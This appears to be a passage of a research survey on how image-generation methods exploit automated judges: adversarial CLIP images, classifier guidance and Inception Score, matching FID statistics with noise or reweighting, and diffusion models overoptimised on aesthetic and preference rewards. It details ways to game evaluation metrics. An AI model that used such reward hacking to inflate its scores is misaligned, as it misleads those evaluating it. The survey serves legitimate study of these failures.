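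Users called the random crops "cutouts". CLIP accepts only small images, 224 pixels on each side in the usual versions. Sloan (2021) explains in *The cutouts* that crops of different sizes let CLIP score both the whole composition and the details. Most of the public notebooks he had seen used 32 to 40 cutouts, mainly because of memory limits. He ran one prompt with 30, 20, 10 and 2 cutouts and found that with fewer cutouts the pictures became fuzzier and more general, though not clearly worse.

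Cutouts also make CLIP harder to exploit. If the noisy part of the gradient were independent between copies, averaging over 32 copies would shrink it by a factor of √32, or about 6. The part that all copies share, such as the push towards a cat's ear, would stay the same. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) add in *FuseDream* that CLIP's training images varied in framing and colour, so random changes of this kind have little effect on how well it recognises what a picture shows.

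Their experiments show that a search restricted to a generator's realistic pictures can still produce an adversarial result. They started BigGAN from a picture of a dog and maximised plain CLIP's score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture still showed the same dog in slightly different colours. When they averaged the score over random changes to the image, the dog soon became a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by about as much in both runs, so one could not tell from that score which run had produced a cat.

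Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, replaced the generator with coloured strokes. Their program starts with random curves and adjusts the position, thickness and colour of each. Without random copies, they write, such methods often produce "adversarial images that fulfill the numerical objective but are unrecognizable to humans". They compared four searches, each of 250 steps:

| What the search adjusts | Random copies of the image | Result |
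| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 strokes | 8 per step | Varied, recognisable drawings |
| 256 strokes | None | High scores, but nonsense to people |
| Pixels | 8 per step | Interesting textures without coherent shapes |
| BigGAN's inputs | As in Murdock's method | Detailed images, but failures on prompts unlike its training data |

Frans and colleagues judged the results themselves, but the differences are large. Using only strokes or only random copies was not enough. Limiting the number of strokes forces the program to draw large shapes, since a few curves cannot reproduce pixel noise. With 16 strokes, the Eiffel Tower was a few straight lines, and with more strokes it gained depth, shading and a background. Unlike BigGAN, strokes can depict almost anything, but the drawings do not look like photographs.

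In guided diffusion, the judge intervenes while the image is forming. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. At each step, the model predicts the average, μ, of the slightly cleaner images that could come next, and guidance shifts that prediction:

μ′ = μ + s · Σ · (gradient of log p(y | x)).

Here x is the current noisy image, p(y | x) is a classifier's probability for the target class y, Σ is the variance of the step, and s sets the strength of the guidance. CLIP guidance replaces log p with CLIP's measure of similarity between the image and the prompt. The diffusion model keeps moving the image towards the kind it learned to make, much as a KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned model close to the original.

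A scoring model trained on clean images is a poor guide early in generation, because the image is still mostly noise. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) measured this problem on simple images of four kinds of sports ball. The classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images but only 26.7% of noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. Its gradients at successive steps were almost unrelated, and it assigned only 16% of the finished images to the intended class.

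Giving the classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture raised this to 39%. Smoothing the gradients over time as well raised it to 86%, and FID fell from 126.5 to 24.3. The same classifier both guided and checked the images, so some of the rise to 86% could be due to exploitation. The fall in FID is better evidence, although Vaeth and colleagues computed it from only 64 images per setting.

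### Two ways to do without a generator

*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) changes CLIP itself through adversarial training, whereas cutouts and generators leave CLIP as it is and limit what the search can do with it. For each captioned image, the training program finds the small change that most reduces CLIP's match with the caption, then trains the image network to match the altered image to that caption. Ganz and Elad kept the changes tiny, about one step out of 255 per colour value, because they wanted useful gradients more than resistance to strong attacks. For a photograph of a dog, ordinary CLIP's gradient is meaningless and blocky, while the retrained model's gradient follows the animal's features.

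The CLIPDraw program, using CLIPAG, generated drawings for 100 prompts. Two other CLIP models were then tested on picking the right prompt for each drawing from all 100.

| Judge used for drawing | Random copies | Right prompt picked, checker 1 | Right prompt picked, checker 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

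Robust training alone helped, but random copies alone helped more on both checkers. Both checkers were CLIP models, so they may share the judge's errors. Ganz and Elad report no human ratings for the comparison.

Ganz and Elad also used CLIPAG to make pictures by changing pixels directly, with random copies and a blurry starting image drawn from a simple statistical model of small pictures. On 30,000 captions, the results had a CLIPScore of 34.7, above the 33.2 of CogView, a generator with about 27 times as many parameters, though a method that optimises a CLIP model has an advantage on CLIPScore. Their FID was worse, at 42.3, against 27.1 for CogView and 12.2 for GLIDE. Ganz and Elad suggest that this is because CLIPAG tends to make colourful, artistic images, while the comparison set contains everyday photographs.

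Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept ordinary CLIP and changed how the program represents the image. They write it as a sum of pictures at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( sum over r of P_r, enlarged to 224 × 224 ),

where P_r is a picture of r × r pixels and the tanh function keeps every colour value in range. The program adjusts all of these pictures at once for 100 steps. There is no generator, and none of the networks needs further training.

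This method lets broad shapes change faster than fine noise, but it doesn't rule out any image, because the largest picture alone could represent any noise pattern. A pixel in the 7 × 7 picture controls a block of about 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels in the result, and its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. If all those gradients push towards a lighter sky, they add up and the whole block changes quickly, whereas gradients that alternate in sign, as in adversarial noise, cancel. The decorrelated waves of Olah and colleagues favour broad shapes in a similar way.

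Fort and Whitaker show what each part of the method contributes. Direct ascent on pixels gave noise. Random shifts, added noise and an average over three CLIP models gave some structure, but the picture became coherent only when the many resolutions were added. They found that the resolutions weren't sufficient without the shifts and noise. Quality still varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. The evidence is example pictures, without ratings.

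Fort and Whitaker's pictures show that a standard CLIP model contains enough information to guide a search to a recognisable volcano, although direct ascent on an image's pixels finds noise first. This makes it hard to attribute CLIP's noise exploits to a lack of information about what things look like. But natural-looking images can be exploits too. Fort and Whitaker had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from spelling out the prompt in the picture.

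### Did classifier guidance exploit the metrics?

Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI introduced classifier guidance for diffusion models in 2021, and it greatly improved the models' FID and Inception Scores. They trained the classifier on noisy images, which avoided the problem that Vaeth and colleagues measured. Both metrics rely on the Inception classifier, however, and in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) raised the possibility that guidance had improved the scores by fooling Inception without improving the pictures, because following a classifier's gradient is also how one makes an adversarial example.

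Ho and Salimans tested this by removing the classifier. They trained one diffusion model to predict the noise in an image both with a class label and without one. At each step, their method combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · (prediction with label) − w · (prediction without label).

This pushes the image towards whatever distinguishes the class from images in general. With w = 0 there is no guidance. No classifier's gradient enters the formula, and because of the way the network makes its predictions, the combined direction is not in general the gradient of any classifier. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, they obtained:

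| Guidance strength, w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

Guidance without a classifier thus cut FID by two-thirds, to below the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier. Large gains on these metrics do not require attacking a classifier. An attack may still have contributed to the original method's gains, but Ho and Salimans's experiment doesn't measure whether it did.

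Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, come closer to testing whether classifier guidance improves FID mainly through adversarial noise. They cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and training loss stay the same, so ordinary training doesn't ensure that the gradients are meaningful. They therefore trained a classifier adversarially on noisy images and used it to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model. FID fell from 5.91 without guidance to 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. If the improvement had come mainly from adversarial noise, a classifier with more meaningful gradients should have improved FID less than the ordinary one, but it improved FID slightly more.

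They also showed people 200 pairs of images, one guided by each classifier, and asked which was more realistic and closer to the label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest had no preference. The ordinary classifier's gradients therefore guided the images less well than they could have, although FID was nearly the same for both classifiers. The survey did not include unguided images, so it doesn't show how much of the original drop in FID people would have seen as an improvement.

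Restricting the search to a diffusion model's outputs does not rule out adversarial images. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a classifier's gradient to make a diffusion model generate them, and concludes that this works by the same mechanism as ordinary guidance. Whether guidance improves the image or fools the classifier depends on how strong the guidance is and on what the classifier's gradient pushes the image toward.

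On balance, the evidence suggests that guidance did not improve FID mainly by attacking Inception. The gains in Inception Score are more doubtful, even when no classifier guides the sampling. Between w = 0.3 and w = 4, the score rose from 158 to 421, far above the value of about 256 that Barratt and Sharma's figures imply for real ImageNet photographs. Over the same range, FID became almost nine times worse. Ho and Salimans report that individual images became more faithful to their class while variety fell, and that strongly guided images had saturated colours. That may be a good result for someone who wants one typical image of a malamute. But if the target includes the variety of real photographs, most of the rise in Inception Score comes from exploiting the metric.

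## Matching the statistics that FID measures

FID compares only summaries of two sets of images, so a program can lower it by changing the generated set's summary, whether or not any picture gets better. Researchers have done this by selecting from finished pictures, by optimising noise and by training generators directly on FID. Some generators trained this way also made better pictures, so deliberately lowering FID is not always an exploit.

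### What the formula compares

Let μ_r and Σ_r be the mean and covariance of Inception's 2,048 features over the real images, and μ_g and Σ_g the same for the generated images. Then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ).

The mean term, ‖μ_r − μ_g‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the two averages of each feature. The remaining term compares the covariance matrices. A covariance matrix has each feature's variance on its diagonal, and its other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

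With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If a feature averages 0.5 in photographs and 0.4 in generated images, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2, FID is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

If the two sets have the same mean and the same covariance, Σ, the mean term is zero and the covariance term is Tr(Σ + Σ − 2(Σ²)^½) = Tr(2Σ − 2Σ) = 0. FID is then 0 even if the sets differ in other ways, because the formula uses only their means and covariances. For example, a feature might follow a bell curve in photographs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but always be −1 or +1, equally often, in generated images. Most photographs would have values between −1 and +1 and no generated image would, but this difference would not affect FID.

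If Inception's features were always normally distributed, matching their mean and covariance would match the whole distribution. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) list this assumption of normality among FID's flaws in *Rethinking FID*. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for any set of features that vary at all, a different distribution has the same mean and covariance. The normal distribution with that mean and covariance is one example, unless the features are already normal, in which case a distribution of random signs works, as in the example above.

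FID also loses information before it applies its formula. The Inception network reduces each picture to 2,048 numbers, and two very different pictures can produce nearly the same numbers. An exploit of FID can rely on the loss of information at either step.

### Selecting from finished pictures

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues began by asking which parts of a picture affect FID. They took the features of 49,999 faces made by StyleGAN2, a generator from NVIDIA, added one more face, and used gradients to find where changing that face would alter FID most. On average, the most sensitive regions lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception classifies a portrait by whatever else is in it, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. In pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the sensitive regions were more often on the animal.

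Their selection of faces by ImageNet class had lowered FID by 11.3%. To get a larger drop, they generated 250,000 faces, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 of these faces at random, using the weights as probabilities, without changing the generator or the images.

| Feature space | Random faces | Reweighted faces | Change |
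| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (standard FID) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50, also an ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues remark that a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be obvious in the pictures, but they could see no improvement. The 10% of faces with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest both mixed realistic and visibly flawed faces in roughly equal proportions, so the optimiser had not simply discarded the flawed ones. The same procedure cut FID by 42 to 72% for cats, cars, places and dogs, while the CLIP-based distance fell by 5 to 11%.

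"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" uses the term "perceptual null space" for the range over which FID can change without a perceptible change in the results. ImageNet classes seem to account for most of it. A further test recorded only which N classes Inception ranked highest for each image, and reweighted the generated faces so that these classes matched those of the real faces. FID fell steeply even for small N, but the CLIP-based distance barely changed. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

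The problem lies more in Inception's features than in the use of means and covariances. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried a version of the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) that in principle responds to any difference between two distributions of features. It uses the same Inception features, and it fell by 88%, so a more thorough comparison of those features would not have exposed the selection.

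Probably little of the gain is real. CLIP's features also distinguish bow ties from seat belts, so a real correction to the share of bow ties would probably have lowered the CLIP-based distance by more than 4%. Some of the gain may still be real, because a set with the right share of bow ties is arguably a more faithful sample of portraits, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues allow for a minor improvement.

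### A leak through the discriminator

A model can match the statistics that FID measures even when nobody is trying to lower FID. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminator in Projected FastGAN works on features from a network already trained to classify ImageNet. This made training much faster and greatly improved FID.

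Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a Projected FastGAN on faces and compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had about the same FID and similar variety. The Projected FastGAN faces had many more distortions. An earlier survey by the method's creators had also found its faces worse and less diverse than StyleGAN2's. The CLIP-based distance matched human judgment, ranking StyleGAN2 well ahead.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that the discriminator's gradients carried information about ImageNet classes to the generator, which then reproduced those aspects of the training photographs more closely than the rest. The training never used FID, but it optimised against a network closely related to the one FID uses. They object only to measuring the benefit of ImageNet pretraining with FID, not to the pretraining itself.

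They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run and usually for tuning a model's settings, partly because of reports from people who had together trained over 10,000 generators. Tuning by FID now looks less safe. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a case in which tuning a generation setting for the lowest FID gave the worst individual pictures, as measured by ImageReward. But ImageReward is also only a metric, and it scores pictures one at a time, so it doesn't measure the variety that FID is supposed to measure.

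### Noise that scores like photographs

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) optimised pixels directly. For each real photograph, they started with random pixels and took 100 gradient steps to bring the image's Inception features close to the photograph's. The resulting images still looked like random noise, but their FID was 1.05 against ImageNet and 9.94 against CIFAR-10.

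These noise images are off-distribution inputs as well as a case of statistic matching. Each has nearly the same features as some photograph, so the two sets nearly match in mean, covariance and any other statistic computed from the features. Replacing FID's formula with another one that uses the same features would therefore not help much.

Alfarra and colleagues also did the reverse, changing real ImageNet photographs by amounts too small to see but chosen to push each one's features away from their original position. FID rose from 0 to about 7,900. As a remedy, they replaced Inception with an adversarially trained copy, and changes of the same size then gave a distance of only 4.5. Distances from different networks are not on the same scale, but a mild blur gave 15.5 with the same robust network, so the invisible changes now raised the distance less than a visible one did.

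Another example from Alfarra and colleagues is less convincing as a fault in FID. StyleGAN2 has a truncation setting that pulls its inputs towards their average, which produces cleaner but less varied faces. At a setting of 0.7 the faces had fewer artifacts than at 1.0, but FID was worse, at 21.81 rather than 2.65. Alfarra and colleagues treat this as FID scoring the worse images as better. But FID is also meant to penalise lost variety, and their robust version ranked the two settings in the same order, so the disagreement is probably about what the metric should measure.

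Chen started with 512 images of random pixels, each 64 pixels square, and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference sample from ImageNet. The images had about 6.3 million adjustable colour values in total, while the mean and covariance contain about 2.1 million distinct numbers. The images remained unrecognisable, but their FID of 24.7 was better than the 58.6 that a separate set of 512 real photographs received against the same reference.

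Most of that gap comes from the small sample and the choice of reference. Features from 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions, out of 2,048. Two samples of 512 photographs vary in somewhat different directions by chance, which raises the FID between them. The effect is still large at ordinary sample sizes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 11.65 for StyleGAN2's faces with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 5.30 for the same generator with 50,000 of each. Since both of Chen's sets of photographs come from ImageNet, the 58.6 is essentially sampling error and would shrink towards zero as the samples grew.

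The noise avoided much of this error because Chen optimised it against the same reference sample later used to score it. The optimiser could therefore reproduce the chance features of that sample as well as the general properties of photographs. Noise that matched the reference perfectly would have scored 0 against it, but about 58.6 against a fresh sample of photographs, the same as the reference photographs themselves. Chen's imperfect match would probably have scored a little worse against a fresh sample.

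In another experiment that supports this, Chen built an artificial two-peaked distribution of features with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, without fitting it to any particular test sample. With 2,000 samples, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for real photographs. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. When Chen instead forced a two-peaked sample of 2,500 to match the reference sample's mean and covariance exactly, its FID was 0.003, while held-out real features scored 19.5.

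Scoring noise the same as photographs is still a serious failure. KID, whose usual estimate is not inflated by small samples, was also practically zero for both the noise and the held-out photographs, although the noise still had the advantage of having been fitted to the reference. Chen proposes a metric that uses the same Inception features but compares similarities between pairs of images within each set. On this metric, the noise scored 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86. So Chen's noise, unlike the noise made by Alfarra and colleagues, does differ from photographs in Inception's feature space, but not in the statistics that FID uses.

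The trick can also hide a complete lack of variety. *MIND* (2026), which proposes another replacement for FID, starts with many copies of a single image and alters each one imperceptibly to match the feature mean and covariance of real images. FID falls considerably, though the copies still look identical to a person.

### Training generators on FID

A generator trained on FID might learn to add such invisible patterns to its images. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj tested this in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020). The covariance term had made FID too slow to use in training, so they found a way to compute it from a much smaller matrix, which cut the time for each step from about 12 seconds to 0.2. They added FID to the training loss of three GANs, and FID on separate validation images improved for all three. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 21.8 to 11.5.

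In one experiment, researchers removed the discriminator from a partly trained BigGAN and trained the generator on FID alone. All 64 pictures they followed changed visibly. Every time they repeated the experiment, a bird without a beak gained something like a beak, and a dog without a head gained ears, eyes or a head.

Some of the generated dogs had two heads. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj suggest that the FID formula may explain why. If one of Inception's features responds to heads, the mean term pushes the average number of heads towards that of real photographs, regardless of which dogs have them. A headless dog and a two-headed dog have the same average as two dogs with one head each. The covariance term would register some of the difference, since it depends on how much the number of heads varies and on which features appear together.

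Other generators did worse. Glow, which was trained without a discriminator, produced unrealistic artifacts when FID was part of its loss. So did one of the GANs when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed its discriminator after 1,000 training steps. They think a discriminator learns to detect such artifacts and so keeps the generator from producing them. BigGAN also had no discriminator during its FID training, but it was much further along when that training began, and only its first two layers were allowed to change. This probably left less room for fine artifacts. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had no raters judge the pictures, and they concluded only that FID training *can* improve them.

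Yang, Geng and colleagues trained a generator to match the statistics that FID measures at a much larger scale in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026). Estimating FID reliably takes tens of thousands of images, far more than a program can pass gradients through at each step. The researchers therefore kept running averages of the features' means and covariances over many recent batches, and passed gradients only through the current batch of 1,024 images. Estimating FID from the current batch alone made their generator worse.

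They also computed a distance using six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. For each network, they divided the generated images' distance from ImageNet's training photographs by the validation photographs' distance from those same training photographs, then averaged the six ratios. The validation photographs score 1 by definition.

One of the generators, pMF-B, makes a picture in a single pass through the network. Training it on FID for 50 epochs lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. The six-network average fell from 13.70 to 10.81. Inception is one of the six, so some of that drop was guaranteed, but the average of the other five also fell, from 16.0 to 12.9, and each of them improved. This is good evidence of a real gain, though a much smaller one than the drop in FID suggests.

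Yang and colleagues also ran a survey in which 17 people cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, they saw two grids of nine pictures of the same ImageNet class and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity. They preferred the tuned generators to the originals in all three families tested, but preferred real photographs to the best generator. However, every tuned generator in the survey had been trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so the survey does not show that people prefer the result of training on FID alone. The only human evidence for that is the researchers' own view that the Inception-trained pMF-B looks better than the original but worse than versions trained on newer networks.

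The results for another generator, JiT, are harder to interpret. JiT normally takes 50 steps and 200 passes through the network to make a picture. Yang and colleagues trained it to make one in a single pass.

| Model | Passes per picture | FID | Six-network average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JiT-B, original | 200 | 3.71 | 15.65 |
| JiT-B, trained on Inception | 1 | 0.76 | 22.48 |
| JiT-B, trained on three networks | 1 | 1.00 | 5.53 |

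Training on Inception cut JiT-B's FID by four-fifths, but its six-network average got much worse. The average also worsened for the two larger JiT models, from 10.73 to 12.75 and from 7.66 to 10.18. These increases could reflect an exploit of FID, but the tuned models also generate images in one pass, while the originals take 200. When Yang and colleagues ran the middle-sized model in one pass without any training, it failed to produce sensible images and its average was 214.75, so training on FID greatly improved one-pass generation.

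The single pass does not explain everything, because the version trained on three networks also uses one pass and its average is far better than the original's. Three of the six networks in that average were used in its training, but the improvement also appears with the other three, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. For the middle-sized model, the distance according to each of these was less than half as large after training on three networks as after training on Inception alone. A one-pass JiT can therefore make much better pictures than the one trained on Inception alone, but FID is slightly lower for the Inception version, so it ranks the two in the wrong order.

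### When a lower FID is a real gain

The size of the drop in FID is weak evidence of whether the pictures improved. The CLIP-based distance is more informative in the following cases, because none of them used CLIP in the optimisation.

| What the researchers did | Change in FID | Change in CLIP-based distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighted StyleGAN2's faces | −66% | −4% |
| Trained JiT-L, the middle-sized JiT, on Inception, compared with the 200-pass original | −70% | −2% |
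| Trained pMF-B on Inception | −76% | −10% |
| Trained pMF-B on three networks | −72% | −58% |

CLIP is not fully independent of the last case, since SigLIP2 also learned by matching images with text. But the distance measured with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, shows a similar difference. It fell by 26% when pMF-B trained on Inception and by 54% when it trained on three networks. CLIP is also not sufficient by itself. For JiT-L, the CLIP distance improved slightly while the DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2 distances all got worse.

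The result depends largely on how freely the optimiser can change the images. It produced noise when it controlled the pixels directly, but mostly better pictures when it adjusted a trained generator in small steps. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues optimised pMF-B for Inception-based scores with training steps 100 times larger than usual. FID still improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and the Inception Score reached 660, nearly three times that of real photographs. But the six-network average rose to 50.66, and the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours. Under the ordinary settings, doubling the training from 50 to 100 epochs lowered both FID and the average slightly, so longer training on FID does not inevitably lead to this kind of exploit.

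The quality of the initial images also matters. A headless dog or an image from a one-pass JiT differs from photographs in ways that are obvious to people and also change Inception's features, so a generator can lower FID by fixing those flaws. StyleGAN2's faces were already good, and the reweighting could not improve individual faces, so it could lower FID only by changing how often different kinds of faces appeared.

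Adding a second training signal also helps if it penalises flaws that Inception misses. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj used a discriminator for this, and Yang and colleagues used additional networks. *AdvFD* (2026) combines the two ideas by adding a feature space that keeps adapting to the generator during training, so that the generator cannot exploit the weaknesses of a fixed one. A discriminator built on ImageNet features, as in Projected FastGAN, helps less because it is likely to share Inception's weaknesses.

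## Exaggerating what aesthetic and preference models reward

FID compares generated images with photographs, so a generator that makes everything more colourful than the photographs usually gets a worse score. Aesthetic predictors and preference models score one picture at a time, without comparing it with photographs. If one of these models has learned that people like vivid colour, a generator can keep adding more of it. Since 2023 researchers have trained image generators directly on these models' scores, and many of the exploits they describe exaggerate features that the models reward.

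### What ratings and choices teach a judge

The most widely used aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes image datasets. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that is a linear model on CLIP's features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + b.

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the numbers CLIP computes for the image, and fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that bring the scores closest to the ratings. Other versions replace the linear formula with a small network. The predictor never receives the prompt, so it can't penalise a picture for showing the wrong thing. Most of the highest-rated images contained artwork, so the features that distinguish artwork from snapshots probably raise the score. A linear formula also has no turning point,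 so if a feature went with higher ratings in the data, more of it always raises the score, as with the straight line in the invented saturation example.

Preference models learn from people's choices between pictures. According to *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best-known ones start from a model that already matches images with text, either CLIP or the similar BLIP, and train it further on those choices. ImageReward starts from BLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP. Like CLIP, HPS-v2.1, a revision of HPSv2, scores a picture by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's, but the further training has changed the embeddings so that the pictures people chose score higher.

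The logistic formula is one way to turn a gap in scores into a probability of being chosen. Liu and colleagues use an older one, the Thurstone model, which assumes that people's impression of each picture varies around its score J with a standard deviation of σ:

P(people choose A over B) = Φ( (J(A) − J(B)) / √(2σ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their setting of σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 means that people choose A about 76% of the time.

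Under either formula, people's choices determine only the differences between scores, so no score means "good enough". Most pairs also come from generators that nobody had yet pushed to extremes, so the choices may not show how much of a trait people consider too much.

### Two ways to train on the score

Black and colleagues called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. At each denoising step, a diffusion model draws the next image from a normal distribution around its prediction, so a program can compute how probable that step was. DDPO generates a batch of pictures, scores them and changes the model's weights in the direction

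average over pictures of [ r · Σ gradient of log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt) ],

where r is the picture's score, x_t is the noisy image at step t and the sum runs over the steps. Steps that led to high scores become more probable. This is a policy gradient, and it needs nothing from the judge except a number. Black and colleagues even used the size of the JPEG file as a score.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, extend the method to newer generators that normally turn noise into a picture along a fixed path. They add randomness to each step so that the generator can try alternatives. They also generate a group of pictures for each prompt and replace r with an advantage:

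advantage = (picture's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

The other approach trains the generator using the reward model's gradient. It computes how each pixel affects the score and how each of the generator's weights affects each pixel, then combines the two to find how each weight affects the score. ReFL, introduced with ImageReward in 2023, and DRaFT, from later that year, both work this way. Tracing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so ReFL predicts the finished image in a single step from a partly denoised one, and a variant of DRaFT called DRaFT-K traces only the last K steps. One-step predictions are often inaccurate while the image is still mostly noise, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*.

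### Where long training led

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to score highly on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. Its output changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. They left overoptimisation for others to study. *PRDP* (2024), which proposes a rival training method, repeated the experiment for 250 epochs. Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, raised the average aesthetic score from 5.49 to 9.52, close to the top of the rating scale, but the model ignored the prompt and made similar images for every animal.

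In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the score was the similarity between the description and the prompt. Pictures of animals washing dishes or playing chess became much more faithful to their prompts, and nearly all became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that drawings of such scenes may be more common than photographs in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The change of style would be a way to raise the score only under the second explanation.

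*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites *DRaFT*, among others, for the extreme saturation or visual noise in pictures from gradient methods, and *Flow-GRPO* for a loss of variety. According to Chen and colleagues, *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* both noted that training on HPS-v2.1 can make pictures overly smooth and glossy, and *DanceGRPO* combined HPS-v2.1 with CLIP to offset the weaknesses of each.

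The direction of the drift depends on the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same generator, FLUX.1-dev, on several reward models, using the same algorithm, Flow-GRPO, and the same 5,000 prompts. Training on HPSv2 led to oversaturated pictures, whereas training on UnifiedReward, which is built on a vision-language model, led to unnaturally dark ones.

Scores from ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor all rose slightly after training on HPSv2, so they did not reveal the oversaturation. But the score on a test of whether pictures meet specific points in their prompts fell from 61.3% to 58.8%, with the largest drop in following the requested style.

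*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used DRaFT-K to train a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Training on PickScore added detail but distorted styles and colours. On GenEval, which checks for the requested objects and their number, colour and position, the colour score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Yet the pictures produced after PickScore training had a higher average score from the aesthetic predictor than those produced with any other reward model in the comparison. Training on plain CLIP collapsed, and the overall GenEval score dropped from 0.69 to 0.13.

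*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tracks a training run that used only CLIP as the reward. There was almost no sign of trouble at step 200, when the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and HPS had fallen by less than 0.1%. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3% and HPS was down 2.8%.

### One style for every prompt

An exaggerated picture can be attractive, and the problem may become obvious only across many prompts. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for variety. The prompts are divided equally into four groups, which specify a face, a painting style, a number of objects, or a tone such as "desaturated, muted colors".

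They compute one measure for each group:

- For faces, a face-recognition network measures the average similarity between generated people, so lower is more varied.
- For styles, they match each generated picture to the nearest painting in a collection and estimate how much of the collection the pictures would reach, relative to real paintings.
- For layout, they measure how little the objects' positions overlap between pictures made from the same prompt.
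- For tone, they add up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across pictures.

They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with four methods, including their own, D²-Align.

| Model | Training steps | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX, untrained | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
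| DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPS score and lost the most variety, including three-quarters of its style coverage. The tonal measure has a weakness, because a generator that picked its brightness at random would score well on it, but a test with twenty human evaluators also showed the loss of variety. They compared sets of pictures from the five models and chose the one that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the untrained FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Equal preference would give each model 20%.

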